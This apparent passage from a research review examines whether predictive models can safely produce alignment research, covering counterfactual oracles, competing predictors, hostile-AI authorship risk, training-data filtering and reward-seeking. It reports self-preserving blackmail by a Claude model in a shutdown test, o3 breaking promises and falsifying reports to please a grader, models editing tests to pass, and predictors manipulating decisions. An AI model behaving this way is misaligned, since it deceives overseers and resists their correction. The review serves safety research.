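2. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens and nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits to learn the true value of F, then rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule, S(F, o).
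3. The rest of the time, people switch the oracle off with no reward and then read its answer.

The reward is I·S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. Nothing it writes can change that value. However, the method only works if people can find out the true value of F after an erasure. For instance, to ask whether a medical treatment works, they would have to be willing to test it without seeing the answer.

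Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only published prediction that would come true for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. This is how the design should work, since the oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its prediction.

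The protection can fail if there is a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world influenced by the second's answer. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, extend the problem to oracles with different owners. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes nobody will read its own answer but expects people to read the other's.

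In the example of the company that would make 6, the first oracle predicts 7.8 if it expects the second to publish 6. If the second anticipates this, it predicts 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The first then raises its prediction again, and the predictions approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was meant to avoid. If there were several self-fulfilling predictions, the oracles could again settle on a harmful one.

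Asking an oracle to imagine that it doesn't exist may not help, because the people in that world would want to build another oracle. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the oracle must imagine a world where nobody can build oracles. They know of no way to train it to do this, since nobody can check predictions about such a world.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider having people commit to ignoring a predictor whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, then asking the predictor what happens in that case. The model might treat that number as evidence that a hostile AI had tampered with the generator, and other predictors could still anticipate its output. They conclude that the imagined world probably must contain no powerful AIs. Removing only the hostile ones would deal with dangerous authors, but self-fulfilling predictions can also arise between harmless predictors.

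### Making predictors compete

A rival approach leaves the other AIs in place and changes how people score predictions. People ask what would happen under each action they might take, rather than what will happen. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a government that introduces social distancing if it expects many Covid-19 cases. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents a surge, so any overall forecast turns out wrong. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. The approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

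A predictor could still give false predictions to influence which action people choose. Hudson gives an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25% of the time, and the decision-maker chooses whichever has the higher predicted chance. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports the true chances, the decision-maker chooses A and its expected score is −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for A, the decision-maker chooses B, and its expected score rises to −0.56 because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem if the decision-maker always chooses the option with the best prediction.

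Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract the others' average score from each one's own. In one version, the decision-maker uses the most favourable prediction for each plan. With two predictors, the incentives change as follows:

- If only one predictor claims that A has a 20% chance, the decision-maker still chooses A. The liar scores −0.92 and the honest predictor −0.69, so after subtraction the liar loses 0.22.
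- If both make the claim, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the truth.
- If one exaggerates B's chances enough to get B chosen, it loses to a predictor that was honest about B.

A predictor gains nothing by steering the decision towards a more predictable plan, because that improves both scores equally. Hudson proves that when no predictor can gain by changing its answers, the decision-maker gets the best plan. No other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike achieves this, so Hudson thinks this incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. A comment on a related post, *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, likens the idea to a betting market on the results of each option, with no subsidy for the traders.

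Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision-maker. A random neural network generated the true outcome probabilities. The training procedure deliberately let models improve their scores by influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all actions improved early on, then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

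In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the reward for it did.

Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information, and predictors have less incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. A limit that matters more for Hubinger and colleagues' plan is that an accurate prediction of an impressive document may still be a prediction of what a hostile AI would write. Competition addresses self-fulfilling predictions, but it would reward this one because it is accurate.

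### The human-level ceiling

Because the plan relies on predicting people, it can't safely produce work that no people could do. Hubinger and colleagues set the upper limit at what any group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Work beyond that limit would almost certainly come from an AI. They say the method will stop working at some level of capability, but they hope the first AI systems able to transform society will still be below the limit and that people can use them to help align the more powerful systems that follow.

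The chess comparison suggests that the practical limit could be lower. People could still play excellent chess in 2022, but an exceptional game was more likely to come from a computer. A predictor would switch to predicting an AI author once an AI was the more likely source of the work, even if people could also have done it. As AIs improved, it would switch at lower levels of quality.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for more than a model can deliver. Developers could order requests from least to most ambitious, measure how much the results improve, and stop when the improvement ends. Beyond that point, a more ambitious request makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without producing better work.

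Below the ceiling, they expect predictors to compete well with AI agents, since a model that predicts people can also predict their plans. But a model predicting a human will say it is human when someone asks, so they suggest having a second model correct such statements.

### Is the imagined world worth asking about?

Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that the plan might work only when nobody needs it. Asking a model to predict the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist then, but dangerous if they are likely to. The plan therefore reduces risk only if people can describe a world safer than the one they expect, such as one where a disaster destroys chip factories. Even then, the probability the model gives to a hostile AI already existing limits how far the risk can fall. The plan also needs a model that still acts as a predictor after developers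 train it to be an assistant.

Another response is to let the model predict a hostile AI but accept only output that can't do harm, such as a proof that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would be enough. They argue that nobody knows how to formally verify most of what people want from a powerful AI, and that the checking process could have weaknesses, especially if people read the output.

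A more fundamental alternative is to ask a model what is true instead of what someone would write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training data that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X". People could then ask for the probability of X without imagining an author. Training would not reward the model for the effects of its answers. If there were several answers, each of which would become true if the model gave it, separate code would choose between them using published criteria.

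This could avoid much of the danger of imitating a hostile author. However, the proposal describes what the data should look like but doesn't give a finished method for producing it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly solves ELK, because a model could have beliefs that it can't express in words. Their safety argument covers a single predictor, and they leave the interaction of several to future work.

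Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to imagining a world in which nobody reads the answer, because anyone who does read it knows that the assumption is false. In one example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and investors will see the reply. If the AI answered 10%, 80% or 90%, the investors' reactions would make that answer correct, though only precariously for 80%. Heitzig wants the AI to report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, because choosing one of these answers would let it influence the founder's future.

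In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly updating the forecast. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, it would be 6 to 10.5. A broader version includes every self-fulfilling answer, but for the start-up that range is 10% to 90%, and the founder would learn very little from it.

Heitzig's objection is strongest for forecasts that people use to make decisions, and weaker for the research that Hubinger and colleagues want, because a good idea from a world without AI could still be useful in this one. Hudson and Treutlein similarly think that a world without AI could produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of powerful AI, because people there would not face that problem.

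The imagined world must also be consistent with the model's training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if a premise flatly contradicts that data, its probability is zero and probabilities conditional on it are undefined, so any prediction could appear valid. A model trained on many references to AI systems may have trouble with the premise that none exist.

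## How far can prompts and training data rule out other AIs?

If a predictor expected a world with no powerful AIs, it would have no hostile AI to imitate and no rival forecasts to anticipate. Prompts and training data can only create that expectation indirectly. A prompt can describe events that would stop anyone from building an AI, but the less likely those events are, the more probability the predictor should assign to a hostile AI already existing and having faked the evidence. Training data can change how a predictor expects AIs to behave, but it is an open question whether it can make a predictor act as if there were no AIs.

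### News from a world with less AI

Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts about events that would slow AI development. The prompt might contain reports that a natural disaster has destroyed chip factories, that a diplomatic crisis has cut supply chains, that computing has become far more expensive, or that an "AI winter" has begun, in which investors and researchers lose interest in the field. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to work for many years. The events don't need to be desirable, only bad for AI development and reasonably likely according to the predictor.

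*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, gives the milder example of a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. American companies design most of these chips and factories abroad make them, so a ban would delay production by a few years while companies built new factories. The United States has often passed protectionist laws, so the news would not be very surprising. Jermyn also imagines a religion whose followers find dignity only in the products of human work and turn civilisation away from AI, perhaps towards space exploration. A sudden change in human values would suggest that an AI is manipulating people, so the prompts should first make AI unlikely for some years and only then introduce the religion, perhaps a month at a time.

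In practice, someone has to forge the documents in the prompt. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post by James Lucassen and colleagues, describes a prompt made of invented press statements, news articles and research papers, followed by the title of a paper that reviews ten years of safety research. The predictor might treat the documents as fiction, or identify them as a prompt and predict how a person would extend it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding more evidence, such as coverage on several days and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. A second model could also pick out the forgeries that look genuine. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work on a very capable predictor, because some things are much easier to check than to forge. They would prefer a predictor that identifies the text as a prompt and still predicts what would follow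 if the contents were real, which they think training could plausibly produce.

### The floor

A hostile AI could forge the same reports. Lucassen and colleagues describe an AI that has secretly taken over a world and expects people in other possible worlds, where it does not exist, to ask predictors for the results of long research projects. It spends a thousand years staging what looks like excellent safety research, with flaws that serve its own ends. If a predictor elsewhere reproduces that research and people act on it, the AI gains influence in their world too. The predictor only has to find this story plausible for the danger to arise.

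How plausible it is depends on three of the predictor's probabilities:

- p: a hostile AI already exists.
- s: such an AI would fake the observation in the prompt.
- q: the observation would come about without any such AI.

The predictor gives a probability of ps to a hostile AI existing and faking the observation, and (1 − p)q to the observation arising with no such AI. Leaving aside the small chance that the AI exists but had nothing to do with the observation, the probability that it is behind the observation is

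ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Chance of the observation without an AI (q) | The AI would certainly fake it (s = 1) | The AI would fake it one time in ten (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 50% |

The observation multiplies the odds that a hostile AI exists by s/q, so it counts against a hidden AI only if s is smaller than q. If the AI could and would fake anything, s is 1 and no prompt can push the probability below p, which is the floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe. They add that once an observation is less likely than p, the predictor should usually expect the hostile AI to be its author. They also think p could be quite high by the time anyone has such a powerful predictor, if only because of uncertainty about what other AI companies have built.

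A prompt can still help, because it also affects the chance that somebody builds a hostile AI later. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% chance that a hidden hostile AI exists today and, if none does, a 30% chance that someone will build one within ten years. With no special prompt, a document from ten years ahead has a 31% chance of coming from a world with a hostile AI. Suppose the prompt then reports a disaster that had a 5% chance of happening and would cut the chance of someone building a hostile AI later from 30% to 2%. Even if a hidden AI would certainly fake the reports, the total falls to 18%. But if the disaster had only a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance that a hidden AI already exists rises to 67%, which by itself is more than double the original 31% total.

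People who write prompts may misjudge these numbers, because the risk depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns, not on their own estimates. The predictor may assign a very low probability to a major nuclear war based on what it has learned about international politics, and a prompt about one would then be much riskier than it seems. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people can ask for the predictor's forecast of a future event before using that event in a prompt. It would be much harder to get its probability for a present that differs from the real one.

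### Does the AI know what people will ask?

Lucassen and colleagues assume that s is about 1, meaning that a hostile AI can anticipate any condition people will set and arrange events to meet it. A reader of their post objected that the argument depends heavily on this assumption. People could draw up ten equally good plans and choose one at random. The AI could then only guess which one they chose, which gives s = 0.1 and the lower figures in the table. There might even be a thousand different weather patterns that would push politics in a useful direction.

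Someone replied in the same discussion that people could gain as much by asking for something vaguer. Take four mutually exclusive events, each with a probability of 1/8. If people pick one at random, an AI that knows the list guesses right a quarter of the time, so s/q = (1/4)/(1/8) = 2. If they instead ask for a world in which any one of the four happened, the AI can certainly arrange that, but the condition now has a probability of 1/2, so s/q = 1/(1/2) = 2 again. The person who replied wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomness.

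The argument applies to an AI that knows the list and wants to fool people. An AI that had to invent the list would guess less accurately, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that not every hostile AI would care about deceiving people who use predictors. So s could be well below 1. But nobody has a way to measure it, and a plan that needs s to be small relies on the motives and foresight of an AI that the predictor has imagined.

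### A risk worth taking?

Lucassen and colleagues compare simulation risk, the danger of reading a manipulated prediction that contains a hostile AI's output, with two other risks. Timeout risk is the danger that somebody builds a dangerous AI before anyone knows how to make one safe. Downside risk is the danger that people act too drastically and their own attempt to build a safe AI goes wrong.

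Since nobody yet uses predictors in this way, simulation risk starts near zero, and adding a little of it lowers the chance of success only slightly. Suppose the chance of running out of time is 50% and the chance of a disastrous attempt is 20%. If the risks are independent, people succeed 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. If predicted research cuts the chance of running out of time to 40% but adds a 10% simulation risk, they succeed 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43% of the time. A research plan that would be reckless if other risks were low can therefore make sense when they are high.

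Under Lucassen and colleagues' assumptions, the potential gain is large. Suppose a research plan has a 10% chance of success and p is 1%. Asking the predictor for a paper from a world in which the plan succeeded yields a genuine solution with probability 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.01), or 91%. But this requires a predictor that can work out what the successful researchers would have written, and they assume one that is competent enough. With a weaker predictor, most of that 91% would be plausible papers that do not solve the problem.

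Lucassen and colleagues also derive a limit on how unlikely a condition can be before it is never worth using. The limit is the odds of a hidden hostile AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. If the probability p of a hidden hostile AI is 1% and the alternative has a 50% chance of success, the limit is about 1%. If the alternative has an 80% chance, its odds are 4 to 1 and the limit rises to about 4%. At the limit, a hostile AI is so likely given the condition that even a guaranteed solution in the remaining cases would only equal the alternative. Lucassen and colleagues would stay far above the limit, because going near it would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts.

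### One long request or many short ones

Research can be divided between requests. If a project has two independent steps, people can ask for a world in which both succeeded, or ask about each step separately. With p at 1%, the formulas in the strategy post give these chances of getting two genuine results:

| Chance that each step succeeds | One request for both | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
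| 90% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 82% |

A single request is slightly better for easy steps because two requests expose people to the floor twice. For hard steps, a single request requires us to assume a coincidence that has a 1% probability, and a hostile AI explains that coincidence about as well as luck does.

Short requests also leave less time for somebody in the predicted world to build a new AI. If the predictor assigns this a 3% chance each year, the chance that a hostile AI appears is 53% for a request covering 25 years of research and 14% for one covering five years. Splitting the 25 years into five separate requests still leaves a 53% chance that a hostile AI appears in at least one of them, if their risks are independent, and Lucassen and colleagues assume that reading a single manipulated document is fatal.

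Making separate requests is safer if their risks are correlated. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which the predictor is certain whether hostile AIs are on the way, and only the people asking are unsure. Then either all the documents come from humans or none do, so further requests add no danger. However, Lucassen and colleagues warn that a hostile AI could keep traces of itself off the internet. The predictor would then be less certain whether the AI exists, and its answers would vary more from one request to the next.

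The method works much better for problems that many people can work on in parallel than for problems in which each discovery depends on the last. Jermyn thinks the predictor will almost certainly infer a powerful AI if someone tries to get fifty years of research by asking for five, putting the results in the next prompt as if they existed today, and repeating. Five years' worth of research is far less likely to appear overnight than over five years.

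This is another reason to ask for less. Each extra detail lowers q, so a prompt should use the broadest condition that would do the job. That is in tension with the advice to add signed statements and repeated coverage so that the predictor treats the documents as credible. Jermyn suggests asking what researchers five years from now wish they had worked on. Such a document would be much less surprising than a finished solution and could save people from pursuing the wrong approach. The researchers in the predicted world also only have to write their solution down before disaster strikes, not put it into practice, so a plan that would be hopeless in reality might still be worth asking about.

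Hubinger and colleagues propose mentioning in the prompt that AI companies have agreed on a relatively safe way of building AIs, so that any AI the predictor still imagines is more likely to be safe. This could backfire if the predictor is certain that the method doesn't work, because news of such an agreement would then suggest a mistake or manipulation.

### A predictor that suspects a simulation

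A predictor might also suspect that its entire training data came from a simulation. It might then predict that whoever runs the simulation is about to change the world arbitrarily. A future hostile AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor's situation, so that the predictor thinks it is probably in one of them and predicts whatever those simulations would show.

The same formula applies, with p now the probability of being in a simulation and s the probability that its operators would show the observation in the prompt. Unlikely observations again make the problem worse. If a random number generator produces exactly the number people wanted, a simulation would explain the coincidence. Hubinger and colleagues consider this floor harder to lower than the other one. Moving the prediction to an earlier date makes it less likely that a hostile AI already exists, but any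 evidence about any date could also appear in a simulation.

A solution would probably have to come from how the predictor represents its "camera", the source of its data. If it has learned to predict one physical process, the one that collects text from the internet for its training, then what a simulated camera would show is irrelevant. If it treats the source as unknown and considers every process that could have produced the data, those processes include simulations. Training does not reward a model for considering simulations, so it might never do so, but a model that had learned a very general method of searching for explanations would consider them anyway. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people would probably need to look inside the model to be confident that it had learned the first, safer representation.

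### Removing what AIs wrote

Developers choose the training data, so they control what the camera sees. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing every text written by an AI while keeping human texts that mention AIs. A predictor trained this way might learn that AIs exist but that their writing never reaches its camera. When asked for an outstanding piece of research, it would then have to predict one written by a human.

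Ruling out other AIs through training data requires an almost perfect filter, because data that includes even some AI text does not teach a predictor "never predict an AI". Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. However, Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and that these are not typical of the whole web.

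Detectors flag some human-written pages and miss some AI-written ones. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and early 2022, when chatbots had written very little of the web, so most of those were probably false alarms. A developer could do without 1% of human pages, but missed AI pages matter more. If AIs wrote 10% of a collection of a billion pages and a filter caught 99% of them, a million would remain. Training only on text from before chatbots would avoid most of this, but the model would lack recent knowledge.

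Even filtering all AI-written text out of the training data might not be enough to rule out other AIs. Nobody knows how to control what a model learns about how its data was collected, and it might learn "AI text is rare" or "AI text looks like this" instead of "AI text never gets through". Hubinger and colleagues think the most serious problem may be that a hostile superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants. That text would pass the filter because humans wrote it, and a predictor that modeled this influence would predict such text.

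### Removing what people wrote about AIs

Developers could go further and remove text that makes hostile AIs seem likely, which would lower p itself. Lucassen and colleagues list this among their trade-offs and warn that it would make the predictor less capable. The predictor might also learn to predict the filter and produce what a censored internet would contain, instead of what a world without AIs would be like.

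The closest experiment is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. Using a list of banned terms, they flagged 9.3% of the main training data, including discussions of AI and stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. They trained one model without the flagged documents. They trained two others with those documents and several billion tokens of new ones, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

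The models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The new documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not like those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of answers in which a model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one its developers would not want.

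| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI had a clear effect, but adding examples of AIs behaving well had a much larger one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never seen an AI face such a decision, while the added documents often show an AI considering the bad option and explaining why it rejects it. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

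These results concern how a model expects an AI to behave and don't show whether it expects AIs to exist. The filter was designed to leave basic knowledge of AI in place, and the prompts described the model as an AI assistant. A predictor could learn that AIs are usually harmless and still attribute every brilliant document to an AI.

### Do the effects last?

Developers usually train a model further after its main training, so it matters whether this erases these expectations. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same assistant training. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers' forum post, also called *Alignment Pretraining*,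 reports that a further round of harmless training moved the models back towards their earlier rates. This suggests that assistant training had partly hidden the original expectations but not replaced them.

A larger test was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, described training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same documents. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, the models still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less. In realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the three models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI added the documents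 only after the main training and did not try removing any text, so the experiment is not evidence against filtering.

Other developers have had more success with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why an earlier Claude model sometimes blackmailed engineers in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The paper's explanation is that in situations safety training had not covered, the model fell back on what it had learned to expect of AIs, probably from science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in these experiments improvements of this kind survived reinforcement learning. In a separate study, Anthropic trained two open models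 on documents about their intended principles and on examples of good behaviour, which reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone came close to these reductions.

The best time to add such text is also unclear. Tice and colleagues found that adding it in the final tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found the opposite for some measures. They inserted short first-person reflections on a document's ethical content into about 10% of the training documents. Models with 3 billion parameters made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas if they saw these reflections throughout training, but not if they saw them only at the end. A model trained without learning from harmful documents didn't make safer choices either. The advantage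 of starting early grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points between their smaller and larger training runs. Adding the reflections late was enough to help models resist users who try to trick them into giving harmful answers.

None of this gives Hubinger and colleagues the predictor they want. AIs wrote nearly 15 million documents for Tice and colleagues and all the reflections for Minder and colleagues, so a model trained on them learns that the text it predicts can come from AIs. Developers would have to choose between a predictor that never predicts AIs and one that predicts better-behaved AIs. The second would make a dangerous author less likely but would not solve the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts.

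Filtering also conflicts with the main use Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, which is producing research on how to control hostile AIs. That research requires a predictor that understands hostile AIs, and the filter removes the text that explains them. A capable predictor might also infer that something like AI exists from the remaining text, such as reports on chip sales or electricity demand. Researchers could test this by asking models trained on filtered and unfiltered data how likely it is that an AI wrote various impressive documents. If the two models gave similar answers, developers would have to change the filtered model's beliefs directly instead of removing the evidence for them from its training data.

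## Does conditioning still work on models trained to act?

Prompts and filtered training data steer a model by changing what it predicts, so they depend on the model still being a predictor. The leading models of 2026 start out as predictors, but developers then train them heavily with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. In an idealised form, this training is a kind of conditioning. Real training can depart from the ideal, and some evidence suggests that it teaches models to aim for a high score from the grader.

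### Reward as evidence

A model that only maximised its average reward would end up giving the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's wishes perfectly. Developers commonly prevent it by penalising the model for drifting from its original probabilities, so that training maximises

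average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original one, then average over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective gives each answer x the probability

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

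where π₀(x) is the original probability, r(x) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The original model gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the grader awards 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies B's weight by e², or about 7.4, and leaves A's unchanged. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.74, so B's new probability is 0.74 / 1.64, or about 45%. Raising B's probability by less or more than this would score lower on the training objective.

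| Model | Chance of B | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reweighted | 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always answers B | 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, B's probability would rise to 94%.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the reweighted distribution has the highest total. Any model's total equals a constant, β log Z, minus β times its KL divergence from the reweighted distribution, and that divergence is positive unless the two are identical. The proof covers an agent's whole course of action on a task as well as single answers.

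This is the same arithmetic as conditioning. If we condition a predictor on an observation that is 7.4 times as likely if the answer was B as if it was A, Bayes' theorem multiplies B's odds of 1 to 9 by 7.4, and B's probability again becomes 45%. The reward acts like the observation "a grader approved of this answer", and β determines how strong that evidence is.

If training reached this optimum, the dangers of conditioning would carry over too. In the earlier example, a hostile AI was ten times as likely as human researchers to publish a convincing solution to alignment. A grader who cannot tell their solutions apart gives both the same reward, which multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and leaves the hostile AI ten times as likely to be the author.

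### From predictor to agent

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion and the network could represent the result. In practice, the penalty matters less than the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues report that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. For the same drift, the penalty can lead to a higher measured reward, but it doesn't give developers more of what they actually want.

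A larger gap is that the formula doesn't describe how the network computes its answers. Two networks could give identical answers in training, one by predicting what a helpful person would write and the other by working out what will score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the idea that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is still a predictor, with a condition built in, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". They consider it plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail.

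One problem is that training reuses parts of the predictor for a new purpose. To predict people, a network needs some machinery for planning, because people plan. Training it to be helpful might at first make it predict a very helpful person, then remove everything about that person except the planning. The other problem is that a condition learned through reinforcement learning has to be stored in the network's weights, unlike a prompt, which people supply from outside. If the condition is complicated, it might be simpler for the network to have some goal of its own and work out what the grader wants as it goes.

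The difference matters because people can redirect a predictor by changing the condition, while an agent might keep pursuing its goal whatever the prompt contained. Reinforcement learning may also lose an advantage of plain prediction. Predicting the next token is a very simple goal for a network that already has a good world-model, so an honest predictor need not be much more complex than a deceptive agent. The goal of satisfying human preferences is far harder to specify. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, or penalising drift, so that the network must still be capable of general prediction.

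### Siding with the grader

A model that seeks the grader's approval usually behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

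Two copies of a model were trained on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents must give the grader and the users conflicting preferences because, in early trials with only one stated preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it.

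Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. When two of those other parties conflicted, the results changed much less between versions. So the shift toward the grader was not just a greater responsiveness to any authority in the documents.

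They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and can then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

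The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents. Learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty therefore barely reduced the promise-breaking, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it. The gap also widened from the early version to the late one in a second task, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

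Models that had learned to cheat showed the same tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they passed by editing the tests. One was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. On a simple choice of coding style, its ordinary version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. The shifts were smaller for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the one that cheated.

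The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. It might also have occurred because later versions absorbed the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a student attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result could mean either that a model does not seek reward or that the documents need more work, since they had to revise their own many times.

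Even the o3 results do not show that the model had stopped being a predictor, because a predictor conditioned on a grader's approval would also change its answers when it acquired new beliefs about graders. Either way, the plan to get research by having a model predict what imagined researchers would write has a problem. Given the opening of a report by careful scientists, such a model might continue with whatever it expected a grader to like instead of what those scientists would write.

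It might do so without mentioning graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations during training and found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text referred to one.

### Why the tendency might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about how models come to misbehave with testable quantities, and to find the pressures that developers would need to change.

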